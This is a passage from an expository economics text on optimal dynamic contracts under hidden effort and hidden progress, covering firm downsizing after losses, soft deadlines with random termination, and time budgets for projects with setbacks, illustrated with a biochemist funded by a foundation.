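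The principal expands the firm before she pays the agent because expansion increases the total value the two share, which makes it cheaper to keep the agent waiting for pay. She expands all the time if expansion costs little enough, and never if it costs too much.

### Three losses, step by step

Suppose b is still $100,000, a careful manager has one loss every ten years on average (λ = 0.1), and a full-size firm earns $171,000 a year before losses of $1 million each. Let r be 5%, ρ 10% and γ 2%, and let expansion cost $1.025 million per unit of size. Solving the principal's equation with these figures gives an expansion threshold of about $200,000 per unit of size and a pay threshold of about $300,000.

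The manager begins with a good record and a continuation value of $250,000. The firm is expanding, but he is not yet paid.

| Moment | Agent's value W | Firm's size K | W per unit of size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first loss | $250,000 | 1 | $250,000 |
| After the first loss | $150,000 | 1 | $150,000 |
| After a second loss the next day | $50,000 | 0.5 | $100,000 |
| Two years later, with no further loss | $72,000 | 0.5 | $144,000 |
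| After a third loss | $22,000 | 0.22 | $100,000 |
| Four more years without a loss: expansion resumes | $44,000 | 0.22 | $200,000 |
| Another 3.4 years without a loss: pay starts | $71,000 | 0.24 | $300,000 |

The first loss only stops the expansion. After the second, the manager has $50,000 left, half of what he would need to have at risk in a full-size firm, so the principal closes half the firm. The third loss costs him only $50,000 because the firm is half its old size, but it still leaves him with too little at risk, so the principal cuts the firm again, this time by more than half.

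When the agent's pay starts, it is about $8,000 a year, compared with $34,000 in a full-size firm. Growing at 2% a year, the firm would then need another 72 years without a loss to regain its original size.

In the same solution, the penalties have costs beyond the $1 million of damage from each loss. The penalty for the first loss takes $100,000 from the manager but leaves the principal $25,000 better off because she owes him less, so together they lose $75,000. The penalty for the second takes another $100,000 from him and costs her about $500,000 because half of a profitable firm is gone. The next day she would rather forgive him and restore the firm, but she has committed not to.

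A fine would transfer money from the agent to the principal without destroying any value. But under limited liability, the principal cannot fine an agent who has no money, and has to punish him by shrinking or closing the firm, which stops profitable work.

### Shrinking to nothing or growing without bound

Repeated cuts could shrink the firm to nothing, but expansion counteracts them. Biais and colleagues prove that shrinking to nothing is either certain or impossible, and so is growing without bound. Which of the two happens is therefore not a matter of luck, though the firm may also do neither.

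They settle the question for some cases in which expansion is cheap enough to go on all the time. The firm shrinks to nothing if γ is close to zero, and it grows without bound if

γ > λ² / (ρ − γ + λ)

With ρ at 10% and γ at 2%, the right side is 5.6% if losses occur once every ten years, so the condition fails and growth is not guaranteed. If losses occur once every twenty years, the right side is 1.9%, so the condition holds and the firm grows without bound despite occasional cuts, though more slowly than in the first best. In a comparable model with Brownian cash flows, the firm is certain to close eventually even though it can invest, because closure there is total and final.

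Biais and colleagues point to evidence that venture capitalists make new funding depend on milestones and that firms in financial distress often shrink. Both findings fit the model, but they would also fit a simpler explanation in which investors learn from bad results that a project is poor. Large firms in the model tend to have long good records and should therefore grow faster than small ones, but on average the data show the opposite, except for plants that belong to firms with several plants.

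The authors also apply the model to bank regulation, where a bank's capital plays the role of W. A regulator would shrink a bank that suffers a large loss when its capital is already close to the required minimum, and would ensure that its managers' pay fell. *Accident Risk, Limited Liability and Dynamic Moral Hazard* (Biais, Mariotti and colleagues, 2008) describes a similar arrangement with an insurer, which covers each accident except for a deductible of b per unit of size. The firm pays the deductible from its cash reserve and has to shrink if the reserve falls too low.

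### Both contracts still reward good results

In both models the threat works only because the agent expects to be paid. The entrepreneur's W is the value of his future dividends, and the manager's W is the value of his future wages. If the manager expected no pay, closing half the firm would only take away his chance to shirk there.

An agent on a fixed salary can lose only what the job itself gives him. DeMarzo and Sannikov consider an agent who enjoys running the project, whatever it earns. He loses this enjoyment if the project is closed, so it strengthens his incentives just as a worse outside option would. In their model the agent is also paid for results, and an agent who steals still enjoys running the project for as long as it lasts. The biochemist, by contrast, receives his stake S only if he completes the project.

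## Green and Taylor: a two-stage project whose first success only the agent sees

In the models of Sannikov and of Biais and his coauthors, the agent has no lasting private information. Green and Taylor (2016) model an agent who does, like a biochemist who has secretly found a compound. The agent's effort is hidden, and only he sees whether he has finished the first stage of the project. The principal cannot fine him, but she can commit fully to a contract. Unlike the foundation in the grant example, she can also pay him for completing the project.

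### The model and its numbers

The project needs two breakthroughs, here the compound and then the successful trial in mice. While the agent works, each arrives at rate λ. While he diverts the money, no breakthrough comes and he gains φ a year. Funding costs the principal c a year. Everyone sees the final success, which brings the principal a prize Π. Only the agent sees the compound, and he cannot prove that he has it. Both parties are risk neutral and do not discount the future, and the agent has no stake in the outcome.

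Suppose each stage takes the biochemist a year on average if he works, the grant costs $100,000 a year, diversion is worth $50,000 a year to him, and the finished drug candidate is worth $1 million to the foundation. With money in units of $100,000 and time in years, λ = 1, c = 1, φ = 0.5 and Π = 10.

If the director could see everything, she would fund the project until he finished. This takes two years on average, so the first best is worth Π − 2c/λ = 8, or $800,000. Both parties know from the start that the project can succeed, and a long wait does not make future success less likely. Stopping early is therefore always wasteful, and a deadline can help only as an incentive.

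Deadlines help here because an agent who shirks still benefits from the funding. Green and Taylor note that the principal could reach the first best if shirking only saved the agent effort and no breakthrough ever came without effort. A bonus that just compensated the agent for his effort would then be enough, because an idle agent would gain nothing from a longer project.

### One breakthrough: a deadline and a falling bonus

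Suppose first that the foundation needs only one breakthrough and that everyone can see it. Let U be the agent's continuation value without a success and R the bonus for succeeding now. He works if λ(R − U) ≥ φ, so the bonus must be at least

R = U + φ/λ

The director pays no more than this. If she has more to give the agent, she gains more by extending the deadline than by raising the bonus, because extra time also makes success more likely.

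At this bonus the agent is indifferent between working and diverting, so U is what he could divert in the time left. With a deadline T, this is φ(T − t) at time t, and the bonus is

R(t) = φ(1/λ + T − t)

The bonus falls over time because an agent who succeeds early gives up more opportunities to divert.

The director's value from a deadline T is

(Π − c/λ)(1 − e^(−λT)) − φT

Extending the deadline slightly helps her only if the project is still unfinished by then, which has probability e^(−λT). But it raises the agent's expected earnings by φ per unit of time whatever happens, because every earlier bonus has to rise with it. The best deadline balances the two:

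T* = (1/λ) ln((λΠ − c)/φ)

In the example, T* is ln 18, or 2.89 years. The bonus starts at about $195,000 and falls to $50,000 at the deadline. The agent has a 94% chance of succeeding in time. The director expects $705,000, compared with $900,000 in the first best for one stage, and the agent expects $145,000. If diversion were worth less to the agent, the deadline would be later, and it would increase without limit as φ approached zero.

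### Why one deadline fails for two stages

Suppose the director now offers a single deadline and a bonus for completing both stages. If the agent has no compound when Δ years remain, his chance of finishing in time is

1 − e^(−λΔ)(1 + λΔ)

which is close to (λΔ)²/2 when Δ is small. Halving the remaining time halves what he can divert but cuts his chance of success to about a quarter. With a month left, his chance is 0.3%, while a month of diversion is worth about $4,200. The bonus would have to be about $1.3 million, more than the drug candidate is worth, before working through the month paid as well as diverting through it. Green and Taylor prove that with any bounded bonus, an agent without a compound gives up at some point before the deadline.

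The director would like to stop funding him then, but keep funding an agent who has a compound. If she announces that funding will end three months early for anyone who hasn't reported a compound, an agent without one will falsely report one and divert $12,500 over those three months.

She could instead offer him $12,500 to admit that he has nothing. He would then be indifferent between lying and telling the truth, and an agent with a compound would still prefer to finish. The director would save $12,500, the difference between what the funding costs her and what diverting it is worth to him. His reports can therefore be useful even though she cannot check them. But she would be paying the agent to leave when he could still be working, and Green and Taylor find a better arrangement.

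### Two promised values and the no-false-progress condition

The contract has to track separate promised values for agents with and without a compound. Let u₁ be the continuation value of an agent without a compound. Let w₁ be what that agent would get by falsely reporting a compound now, and let w₂ be what an agent with a compound would get by reporting it now.

An agent without a compound tells the truth only if

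w₁ ≤ u₁

This is the no-false-progress condition. If the director allows D more years after a report, a liar can divert for the whole of that time, so w₁ is at least φD. The condition therefore limits the time she can allow:

D ≤ u₁/φ

If she owes $50,000 to an agent without a compound, she can give an agent who reports one at most a year to finish. A larger bonus for completion would make the compound more valuable to an agent who has it, but would not let her allow more time. In the single-stage contract, by contrast, she could turn any increase in the agent's promised value into a later deadline.

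The agent must also be willing to look for the compound, which requires

λ(w₂ − u₁) ≥ φ

Both conditions hold with equality in the best contract. The director wants to allow as much time as possible after a report, and she has no reason to offer a larger reward for the compound than she must. An agent with a compound must also prefer reporting it to hiding it. Green and Taylor first solve the problem without this requirement, then check that the solution satisfies it.

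While the agent works without a compound, his promised value follows

du₁/dt = −φ + σu₁

where σ is again the termination rate. If the director never ends the project at random, u₁ falls by $50,000 a year, as in the single-stage contract. If she does, u₁ must grow by an extra σu₁ a year to compensate him for the risk of losing it.

### Why the director ends the project at random

Once the agent reports a compound, the director's value is

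F₂ = (Π − c/λ)(1 − e^(−λu₁/φ)) − w₂

The first term is the value of the remaining stage times the probability that he finishes it in the time she can allow. Before a report, if she does not end the project at random, her value F₁ satisfies

λF₁(u₁) = λF₂ − c − φF₁′(u₁)

where w₂ = u₁ + φ/λ. The left side and the first term on the right together account for the change in her value when a compound arrives. The other terms are the cost of funding and the effect of the steady fall in u₁.

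If she let u₁ run down to zero, F₁ would be convex near zero, so she would gain from a lottery over u₁. F₁ would be convex there because two breakthroughs in a short time are so unlikely that doubling the time more than doubles its value. An agent without a compound gives up near a deadline for the same reason.

Suppose she owes $33,000 to an agent who has no compound, enough for about eight months of funding. If she lets those months run out, the rest of the project is worth about $80,000 to the two of them together. She could instead toss a coin, ending the project on heads and doubling her promise to $66,000 on tails. He is equally well off on average, but the rest of the project is now worth an average of $159,000 to the two of them.

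The lottery stops being useful once the promise is large enough. Green and Taylor call this level u_s and find it by drawing a straight line from the origin that just touches the curve F₁:

F₁′(u_s) = F₁(u_s)/u_s

The slope of the line is what she gains per unit of promised value by using the lottery. Many curves satisfy the equation for F₁, and each has its own point of contact. The highest curve is the one whose second derivative is also zero at that point, which gives

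(λu_s/φ + 2) e^(−λu_s/φ) = (λΠ − 2c)/(λΠ − c)

In the example the right side is 8/9, and u_s is 0.66, or $66,000.

The director doesn't have to wait until the promise falls below u_s and then toss a coin. When it reaches u_s, she can hold it there by ending the project at the rate that makes du₁/dt zero:

σ = φ/u_s

This is about 0.76 per year.

### The soft deadline, the report and probation

Above u_s, the solution for the director's value is

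F₁(u) = (Π − 2c/λ) [1 − ((u − u_s + 2φ/λ)/(u_s + 2φ/λ)) e^(−λ(u − u_s)/φ)] − u

She starts the agent at the promise that makes this largest, which is 2.13, or $213,000. The promise falls by $50,000 a year, so it reaches $66,000 after about 2.95 years, which is the soft deadline.

The director asks for no report until then. If the agent completes the project, he receives a bonus of u₁ + 2φ/λ. The first term compensates him for his remaining opportunities to divert, and the second adds $50,000 for each of the two breakthroughs. The bonus falls from $313,000 at the start to $166,000 at the soft deadline.

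At the soft deadline, the director asks whether he has a compound. If he says yes, he gets a hard deadline about 1.32 years later. If he says no, he goes on probation, during which she keeps funding him but may end the project at any moment, at the rate σ. If he reports a compound while on probation, he gets the same 1.32 years from that date.

| Where the project stands at the soft deadline | Chance | What happens next |
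|---|---|---|
| Complete | 79% | The agent has already had his bonus |
| Compound found, mouse trial unfinished | 15% | He has 1.32 years left and finishes in time with probability 73% |
| No compound | 5% | Probation: he finds a compound before the director stops him with probability 57%, and then has 1.32 years |

An agent without a compound has no reason to lie. If he falsely claims to have one, he can divert for 1.32 years, which is worth $66,000. Admitting that he has none and working through probation is also worth $66,000, because it gives him a 57% chance of finding a compound, which would be worth $116,000 to him. An agent who has a compound strictly prefers to report it. If he hides it, his best plan is to divert until the director stops him, which takes 1.32 years on average and is worth $66,000 instead of $116,000.

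Instead of drawing lots every day, the director can secretly draw a single date when probation begins and stop the project on that date if the agent has reported nothing. After a report, several bonus schedules work equally well, including one that starts at $204,000 and falls to $88,000. Each must be worth $116,000 to an agent with a compound, keep him working and give a false reporter nothing extra.

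The agent makes at most one claim of progress, and none if he finishes before the soft deadline. *Contracting for Experimentation with Private Findings* (2026) has a related structure, in which success is public but only the agent sees the findings. It likewise reduces every possible contract to a series of recommendations and a single report.

The director's value is about 5.24, or $524,000, and the agent's is $213,000. Together they get 92% of the first best. The probability of completion is slightly higher, about 93%, though Green and Taylor treat the two as equal. The difference comes from the cost of finding compounds that the agent then fails to develop in time.

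If the agent had more bargaining power, only the soft deadline would need to change. Green and Taylor prove that a later deadline gives him a larger share and makes completion more likely, while probation and the time allowed after a report stay the same.

Some worthwhile projects get no funding at all. The director funds a two-stage project only if

λΠ − 2c ≥ 2φ + λφT*

With the other numbers unchanged, she would fund the drug candidate only if it were worth at least $387,000, compared with more than $200,000 in the first best.

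### What hidden progress costs, and what reports are worth

If everyone could see the compound, the director could set a separate deadline for each stage. Green and Taylor describe the solution for that case as close to this. In the example, the agent would have 3.48 years to find the compound. When he found it, he would get an extra year on top of the time he had left.

The values of the different arrangements in the example are as follows.

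| Arrangement | Director's value | Agent's value |
|---|---|---|
| Effort and progress both observed | $800,000 | $0 |
| Effort hidden, progress observed | $566,000 | $174,000 |
| Both hidden, with reports and random termination | $524,000 | $213,000 |
| Both hidden, with one fixed deadline and no reports | $522,000 | $216,000 |

Hidden effort costs the director $234,000, and hidden progress costs her only another $42,000, most of which goes to the agent. Together, the reports and the soft deadline earn her about $2,500 more than the best contract with one fixed deadline. They matter more when the project is barely worth funding. If the drug candidate were worth $500,000, they would raise the project's value to her from about $76,000 to $81,000.

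Hu (2014), in *Financing Innovation with Unobserved Progress*, studies contracts with one fixed deadline and no reports. The project again needs two breakthroughs, but time is divided into periods, and every dollar the agent diverts is worth a full dollar to him. In the best contract of this kind, an agent who has made no progress works for most of the time and then diverts funds until the deadline. The principal tolerates this because keeping him at work would require too large a bonus.

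Hu also finds that a late success can earn a larger bonus than an early one. In the running example, the best fixed deadline is 4.33 years, and an agent without a compound gives up about three weeks before it. The bonus can fall steadily to $103,000 and then jump to about $1 million for those last three weeks, when only an agent who already has a compound has a realistic chance of earning it. The prospect of the large bonus keeps an agent without a compound looking for one until those weeks begin. Hu compares this pattern with shares that start-up founders receive only after a set time.

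Hu argues that progress reports from the agent would not help the principal. If the principal gave an agent with progress a later deadline, an agent without progress would claim to have some, and paying him to be honest would cost as much as funding him until the later deadline. This holds for fixed deadlines when the agent gets the full value of any money he diverts, but Hu does not consider random termination. Green and Taylor show that reports combined with random termination do better.

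In Hu's model, where a project has an outside deadline that neither party can extend, the principal and agent can gain more in total when the principal cannot see progress. A principal who can see that the agent has not yet had the breakthrough may stop him earlier than is efficient, because doing so lowers what she has to pay him. She loses this option, and is worse off, when she cannot see whether the breakthrough has happened.

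### Paperwork, a harder first stage and an agent kept in the dark

Green and Taylor ask whether the director should make progress reports burdensome to write. Suppose the agent can report informally with no effort or fill in a formal report, which imposes a burden of ρ in time and trouble whether or not it is true. The formal report contains no information that he couldn't have given informally. But the burden makes a false report less attractive, so the director can allow ρ/φ more time after a formal report without giving the agent a reason to lie. The agent bears this burden only if he has not finished by the soft deadline.

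They prove that a small reporting cost helps the director. In the running example, a report that costs the agent the equivalent of $10,000 allows him ten more weeks and raises her value to about $532,000. This gain is larger than the gains from free reports and random termination combined. But if the paperwork is too burdensome, compensating him for it costs her more than she gains.

The two stages also need not be equally hard. The search for a compound could take longer than the mouse trial while the expected total stays at two years. Green and Taylor prove that a slightly harder first stage helps the director, because her contract allows more time on average before a report than after it. In the example the gain is tiny. A split of about 1.15 and 0.85 years is close to the best she can do, and it adds less than $1,000.

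If one stage takes up almost all of the work, the principal loses the benefit of dividing the project, and her value approaches the $492,000 she would get from a single breakthrough that took two years on average. *Dynamic Contracting With Unobserved Progress* (2015), a University of Pennsylvania thesis with the same basic model as Hu's, similarly concludes that when the agent can do the tasks in either order, the principal should have him do the harder one first.

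The agent profits from knowing more than the director, so she might prefer that he didn't know whether he has a compound either. For instance, she could send his samples to a laboratory that tells nobody the results until the end. Without the results, the agent would not give up as the deadline approached, and a single deadline would then be the best contract. But the director could no longer put only the agents without a compound on probation, so random termination would also stop projects that had passed the first stage.

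Green and Taylor prove that the principal always does worse by keeping the agent uninformed. In the running example the loss is again only about $2,500, so even a small practical advantage of secrecy could outweigh it.

### Soft deadlines in practice

Green and Taylor point to grant rules that resemble their contract. The ALS Association, an American charity that funds research on a nerve disease, continues paying a multi-year grant after the first year only if progress reports are satisfactory. The National Institutes of Health warns researchers whose reports are extremely late that they risk losing funding, but doesn't say when they would lose it or how likely that is. Green and Taylor know of no funder that announces a random deadline. Vague rules are weak evidence for the model, because a funder that only wanted discretion would write the same ones.

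The contract also needs more commitment than such rules provide. When the secret date arrives during probation, the director has to stop a project that is still worth $252,000 to her and $66,000 to the biochemist, so both would rather continue, as they would at a hard deadline. Long-term commitment is not always necessary when progress is public. In the basic model of *Optimal Project Management*, where the agent can also save and borrow freely and either party can pay the other, a series of short-term contracts does as well as the best long-term one.

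The model also assumes that the biochemist's compound, once found, can never turn out to be a false lead. Feng and coauthors study the case where it can. Finally, the model assumes that the director can pay him a bonus for finishing, which is his only reason to work. If she could not, he would need a stake of his own in the project, and she would have to choose the deadlines to suit that stake.

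## Feng and coauthors: setbacks that only the agent sees

*Setbacks, Shutdowns, and Overruns* (Feng, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) studies a project that can fall back to its starting point any number of times. The principal cannot see the agent's effort, progress or setbacks. She cannot fine him, but she can commit fully to a contract and pay him for delivering the finished project, which everyone can see.

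Suppose the biochemist has to turn a compound into a drug candidate, which takes a year of work if nothing goes wrong. At any point he may discover that the compound is toxic and have to start again with another. In general, the project is complete once the agent has worked for a total time L without a setback. While he works, setbacks arrive at rate λ (in this section, λ does not denote the rate of breakthroughs), and each erases all his progress. While he diverts the money, he gains φ a year, his progress stands still and no setbacks arrive.

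Setbacks are therefore discoveries that the agent makes by working, whereas in Biais and coauthors' model carelessness makes losses more likely. Feng and coauthors note that if shirking caused the setbacks, a hard deadline of L and a fixed reward for delivery would achieve the first best.

Let L be one year and λ one per year. As before, funding costs the director $100,000 a year and diversion is worth $50,000 a year to the biochemist, but the drug candidate is now worth $500,000 to the director. Each attempt has a 37% chance of succeeding. If the biochemist always works, the project takes (e^(λL) − 1)/λ years on average, here 1.72, so the first best is worth $328,000. A setback doesn't make the next attempt less likely to succeed, so cancelling the project is always wasteful.

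### The penalty for a setback

The director knows how long an attempt takes. If a year passes with neither a drug candidate nor a reported setback, she knows that the biochemist has deceived her. To divert money without being caught, he needs an excuse for the lost time. He can divert for three months and then invent a setback, or he can keep quiet about a real one, divert for a while and report it later.

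Feng and colleagues prove that, in the best contract, removing the temptation to delay a report also removes every other temptation. Let J(x) be the fall in the agent's continuation value when he reports a setback after making progress x. Between setbacks, his continuation value must rise at rate λJ(x) to compensate him for the risk of this loss.

Suppose a real setback occurs and he hides it for a time δ. He gains φδ from diversion. His promised value also keeps rising, because the director believes he is making progress. When he finally reports, he loses J(x + δ) instead of J(x). He prefers to report at once if

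J(x + δ) ≥ J(x) + φδ + λ ∫₀^δ J(x + s) ds

This is the no-postponed-setbacks condition. The director uses the smallest penalties that satisfy it, since larger ones would bring wasteful cancellation closer. For a very short delay the condition then becomes J′(x) = φ + λJ(x). A setback before any progress costs the agent nothing, so

J(x) = (φ/λ)(e^(λx) − 1)

In the example, a setback after three months of progress costs the biochemist $14,000, and one after nine months costs him $56,000.

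### Why the contract is a time budget

If δ years pass between two times the agent starts again from nothing, his value first rises by λ ∫ J and then falls by J(δ). By the formula for J, the net change is exactly −φδ, so his value at each restart is lower than at the previous one by the amount he could have diverted in between.

The director can produce these losses with a clock. She grants a time budget of B years, which counts down while the project runs, and the agent's continuation value is always

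U = φB + J(x)

The first term is what he could divert in the time left, and the second is the value to him of his progress.

The agent needs no further punishment for an early setback, because it wipes out his progress, and with it J(x), while the clock keeps running. He also gains nothing by inventing one. If he diverts for three months and then reports a false setback, he has made $12,500 but used up three months that were worth $12,500 to him.

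When he completes the project, his progress is L, so the final payment is

φB + (φ/λ)(e^(λL) − 1)

which here is $86,000 plus $50,000 for each year left on the clock. The fixed part makes an agent with no progress just willing to start. The bonus for finishing early replaces the diversion he gives up by finishing, and it is linear in the time left because every month of diversion is worth the same. A stake of fixed size could replace the fixed part of the payment, but it would not rise with the time left.

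### Why a late setback leads to a lottery

Suppose the biochemist suffers a setback with six months left before the deadline and can no longer finish in time. If the deadline were hard, he would say nothing and divert money for six months, which is worth $25,000 to him. The director could pay him $25,000 to admit the setback and stop, but that would end the project.

Under the best contract, she instead resets the clock to L with probability B/L and otherwise cancels the project without paying him. A year on the clock is worth $50,000 to him, so an even chance of it is worth $25,000, the same as he could get by hiding the setback. The project with a year on the clock is worth $141,000 to her, so the same chance is worth about $70,000, whereas severance would cost her $25,000.

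The principal cannot extend the project every time, because the agent could then report setbacks and divert money indefinitely. An extension to less than L would leave him too little time to finish. A smaller chance of a longer extension would be just as good for him but worse for her, because each additional year adds less to the chance of completion than the one before.

Until the clock falls to L, a setback does not change the contract's terms, so the director can fund the project up to that point without asking for reports. That point is therefore a soft deadline, as in Green and Taylor's contract. Unlike in their probation, the agent here risks random cancellation only when he reports a setback, and the risk is greater the less time he has left.

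### Choosing the budget

The agent's value can have no predictable trend while he works honestly. Time on the clock is worth φ a year to him, so its steady loss must be balanced, on average, by what he gains from progress. His progress is worth J(L) to him if he completes the project and nothing if it ends in cancellation. The lotteries leave his average value unchanged. If p is the chance of completion, then

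φ × (expected duration) = p J(L)

The chance of completion is therefore the project's expected duration under the contract divided by its expected duration in the first best. The director's value is p times the project's first-best value, minus the φB she promises the agent.

| Initial time budget | Chance of completion | Director's value | Agent's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 58% | $141,000 | $50,000 |
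| 2 years | 84% | $177,000 | $100,000 |
| 3 years | 94% | $159,000 | $150,000 |

The best budget in the example is almost exactly two years. With that budget, the project lasts 17 months on average, which leaves about seven months of slack.

For a less valuable project the director may allow no slack at all. Feng and colleagues call a budget of L a short leash, because every setback then triggers a lottery. In the example it is best if the drug candidate is worth between $258,000 and $308,000. A short leash also suits projects in which setbacks are rare, since most of them finish on the first attempt anyway. The director funds a project only if

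λΠ > (c + φ)(e^(λL) − 1)

where c is the yearly cost of funding and Π the value of the finished project. She therefore refuses a drug candidate worth less than $258,000, although in the first best anything worth more than $172,000 would be worth developing.

### One project from start to cancellation

Suppose the biochemist starts with a budget of 24 months, works honestly throughout and is unlucky.

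| Month | Event | Months left afterwards | His value afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Funding starts | 24 | $100,000 |
| 9 | First setback, with 15 months left: no lottery | 15 | $62,500 |
| 18 | Second setback, with 6 months left: 50% chance of extension, which he wins | 12 | $50,000 |
| 21 | Third setback, with 9 months left: 75% chance of extension, which he wins | 12 | $50,000 |
| 30 | Fourth setback, with 3 months left: 25% chance of extension, which he loses | 0 | $0 |

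Just before the first setback, the project was worth $118,000 to him because he had made nine months of progress. If his second attempt had succeeded, he would have delivered the drug candidate in month 21 and received $98,000. Instead, the director has spent $250,000 and has no drug candidate. At the start, she expected to spend about $145,000 running the project.

Every extension returns the project to the same position, with no progress and a year remaining. From there, it has a 37% chance of finishing on time, a 21% chance of finishing late, a 34% chance of being cancelled within the year, and an 8% chance of being cancelled later. The contract does not limit the number of extensions, so a project can run for any length of time before it is cancelled.

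More frequent setbacks make overruns more common only up to a point. According to the *Supplement to “Setbacks, Shutdowns, and Overruns”* (2024), the chance that a project on a short leash runs over peaks at about 39%, when the agent can expect 3.34 setbacks in a span L of work. Above that rate, early cancellation becomes so likely that fewer projects last long enough to run over.

Feng and colleagues argue that real overruns and cancellations are therefore partly a consequence of good contracts, and not always of incompetence. They mention a case-file system on which the FBI spent $170 million before cancelling it in 2005, and a nuclear plant in South Carolina that had cost $9 billion when its sponsors abandoned it in 2017. The FBI's director, Robert Mueller, blamed the type of contract, which covered the contractor's costs and added an award fee. In a 2021 draft, Feng and colleagues reply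 that the best contract in their model has this form. But the award in their model follows a formula fixed at the start, whereas under American procurement rules an award fee depends on the government's judgment of the work.

The model explains why some projects run over, but it explains less well why the typical project does. Feng and colleagues cite a report that large capital projects typically finish 20 months late and 80% over budget. In their model both sides know how often setbacks occur, so the expected duration is right on average, with early endings balancing the overruns. Typical projects would exceed their budgets by so much only if the budgets had assumed that little would go wrong.

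### If the director cannot commit to the lottery

After a late setback, the director and the biochemist would both prefer an extension to cancellation. Feng and colleagues conclude that no renegotiation-proof contract is possible, since the agent works only under some threat of termination. They then consider a milder problem, in which the director can commit to stop when the clock reaches zero because anyone can see that the biochemist has delivered nothing. But nobody can check the odds of the director's lottery, so if an extension is worth $141,000 to her, she will always grant it.

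She is willing to draw lots only if an extension, like cancellation, is worth nothing to her. One way to ensure this is to make the extension very long. In the example, with about six and a half years left, the biochemist's expected share would use up all her gains. After a setback with six months left, he would get about an 8% chance of this extension, and that chance is again worth $25,000 to him.

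Alternatively, she can keep the one-year extension and the original odds, but let an agent who wins the extension quit at once with $50,000 in severance. If he quits with probability 64%, the expected severance cancels out her expected profit from the cases in which he works. This requires him to quit with exactly that probability, even though he is indifferent between quitting and working.

Both arrangements give the director the same value, which is lower than with full commitment. Feng and colleagues prove that her best initial budget is still at least as long as it would be with full commitment. The lack of commitment hurts her only after a late setback, and a longer budget makes it more likely that the agent finishes before one can happen.

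In the example, the best budget rises from 24 months to about 29. The director's value falls from $177,000 to $155,000, while the biochemist's rises from $100,000 to $123,000. If the director kept the budget at 24 months, her value would be $151,000, so the extra time recovers only a small part of her loss.

### Setbacks that kill the project or erase only part of it

Some setbacks may be impossible to fix. The 2022 draft by Feng and colleagues adds a severance payment of φB for reporting such a setback and leaves the rest of the contract unchanged. The payment equals what the agent could divert by staying silent until the clock ran out, so he has no reason to hide the setback.

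The same draft also covers setbacks that erase only part of the agent's progress. In one example, the project has two stages and a setback wipes out only the work done in the current stage. The biochemist might lose months of animal trials but keep the compound. The director can't see which stage the project is in or how much progress the agent has made within it.

Feng and colleagues prove that any optimal contract for such a project still relies on termination and a single payment on completion. The agent could divert money the whole time and still make any series of reports. So if the director owes him $100,000 at the start, the contract cannot let any series of reports bring him more than two years of funding on average.

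The clock becomes an expected time budget, which falls by one day per day on average but can jump up or down when the agent reports. The final payment may depend on the whole history of his reports, not only on the time left. The proof does not assume that an optimal contract exists. It does not determine how far the clock should move after a setback in either stage, which would require solving the two-stage model.

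## The two-stage project when the agent cannot be paid for results

Green and Taylor give the biochemist a bonus for finishing. Suppose the director cannot pay one, and everything else about their project stays the same. The biochemist's effort is still hidden, only he sees the compound, and the director can still commit fully to her funding decisions. His reward for finishing is now his stake, S, which she can neither raise nor withhold. The calculations below are an illustration, not a published theorem, but they use Green and Taylor's conditions for effort and honesty.

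The numbers are also the same. The breakthrough rate λ is 1 per year, and in units of $100,000, φ = 0.5, c = 1 and Π = 10. Finishing is worth $400,000 to the biochemist in reputation and future jobs, so S = 4.

### With no stake, reports carry no information

If S were zero, the biochemist would gain nothing from either breakthrough and would divert money for as long as the funding lasted. Whether or not he had a compound, he would make whichever report brought the longest funding. The director could therefore learn nothing from his reports, and her best choice would be not to fund him.

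The agent in *Setting Interim Deadlines to Persuade* (2022) has interests similar to the biochemist's. All of the profit goes to the principal, and the agent benefits from using the funds, so she wants the principal to continue the project for as long as possible. But she chooses an information policy that generates the messages the principal sees, whereas the biochemist can only make claims.

### One stage: the most a stake can achieve

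Suppose first that the project needs only one breakthrough. The biochemist works if

λ(S − U) ≥ φ

where U is his continuation value without a success. He must therefore expect no more than S − φ/λ, or $350,000, from carrying on. If he works for as long as the funding lasts, he gains only by finishing, so U is S times the probability p that he finishes. This gives

p ≤ 1 − φ/(λS)

which is 87.5% here. No funding rule can do better. When he first starts to work, U must satisfy the condition, and U is never less than S times his chance of finishing.

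A hard deadline reaches this limit. With Δ years left, a working agent has U = S(1 − e^(−λΔ)), and he is willing to work if Δ is at most

(1/λ) ln(λS/φ)

In the example this is 2.08 years, or about 25 months. If the director allows three years, the agent diverts money for the first 11 months and then starts work. His chance of finishing is still 87.5%, and the extra 11 months have cost her $92,000.

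The paid contract for one stage had a 94% chance of success, although its largest bonus was only $195,000. A stake of $400,000 is less effective because the agent can win it later as well as now. The larger the stake, the more he expects to gain from carrying on, so the less he loses by putting off work. The director could adjust her bonus to the time left, but the stake is the same on every date.

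### Why a salary can make things worse

Now suppose the biochemist also receives a salary while the project runs, and that it pays w a year more than he could earn elsewhere. Success ends the project and with it the salary. If he works throughout, the project lasts p/λ years on average, so U is p(S + w/λ), and the limit becomes

p ≤ (λS − φ)/(λS + w)

A salary w of $50,000 a year lowers the agent's highest chance of finishing from 87.5% to 78%, and shortens the longest deadline that keeps him working from 25 months to 18. For the two-stage project, the same salary lowers the highest chance of finishing from 75% (derived below) to 58%.

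A salary that runs to a fixed date has no effect on the agent's effort, because he receives it whether or not he finishes early.

### Two stages when the director can see the compound

Let V be the agent's continuation value once he has a compound. He works on the mouse trial only if V is at most S − φ/λ. He searches for the compound only if finding it would raise his value by at least φ/λ, so U can be at most V − φ/λ. Together these conditions give

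U ≤ S − 2φ/λ

If he works whenever he has funding, U is again S times his chance of finishing, so

p ≤ 1 − 2φ/(λS)

which is 75%.

If the director could see the compound, two hard deadlines would reach this limit. She would give him 1.95 years to find the compound and, from the day he found it, another 2.08 years to finish the mouse trial. He would pass the first stage with probability 6/7 and, if he did, the second with probability 7/8.

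### Why a fixed first-stage deadline fails

When only the biochemist sees the compound, he can undermine the first deadline in two ways.

If he has no compound when it arrives, he can claim to have one and gain 2.08 years. His best plan is then to keep searching until eight weeks before the end and divert money after that, which would give him a 61% chance of finishing. The false report is worth about 2.46 units to him, or just under $250,000, while admitting the truth is worth nothing.

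If the agent finds a compound early, he can keep quiet and divert money until the first deadline, report the compound that day, and still have 2.08 years for the mouse trial.

Every agent who has not finished therefore reports a compound on the last day, and the two deadlines become a single deadline of about four years. The chance of completion rises to 84% because the funding lasts longer. But the biochemist diverts the money for 13 months on average, and the director's value falls from $589,000 to $547,000.

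### Random termination with reports

The director can get back to 75% by ending the project at a random time, at a rate σ of 1/6 per year, unless the agent reports a compound first. Once he reports one, she gives him 2.08 years to finish.

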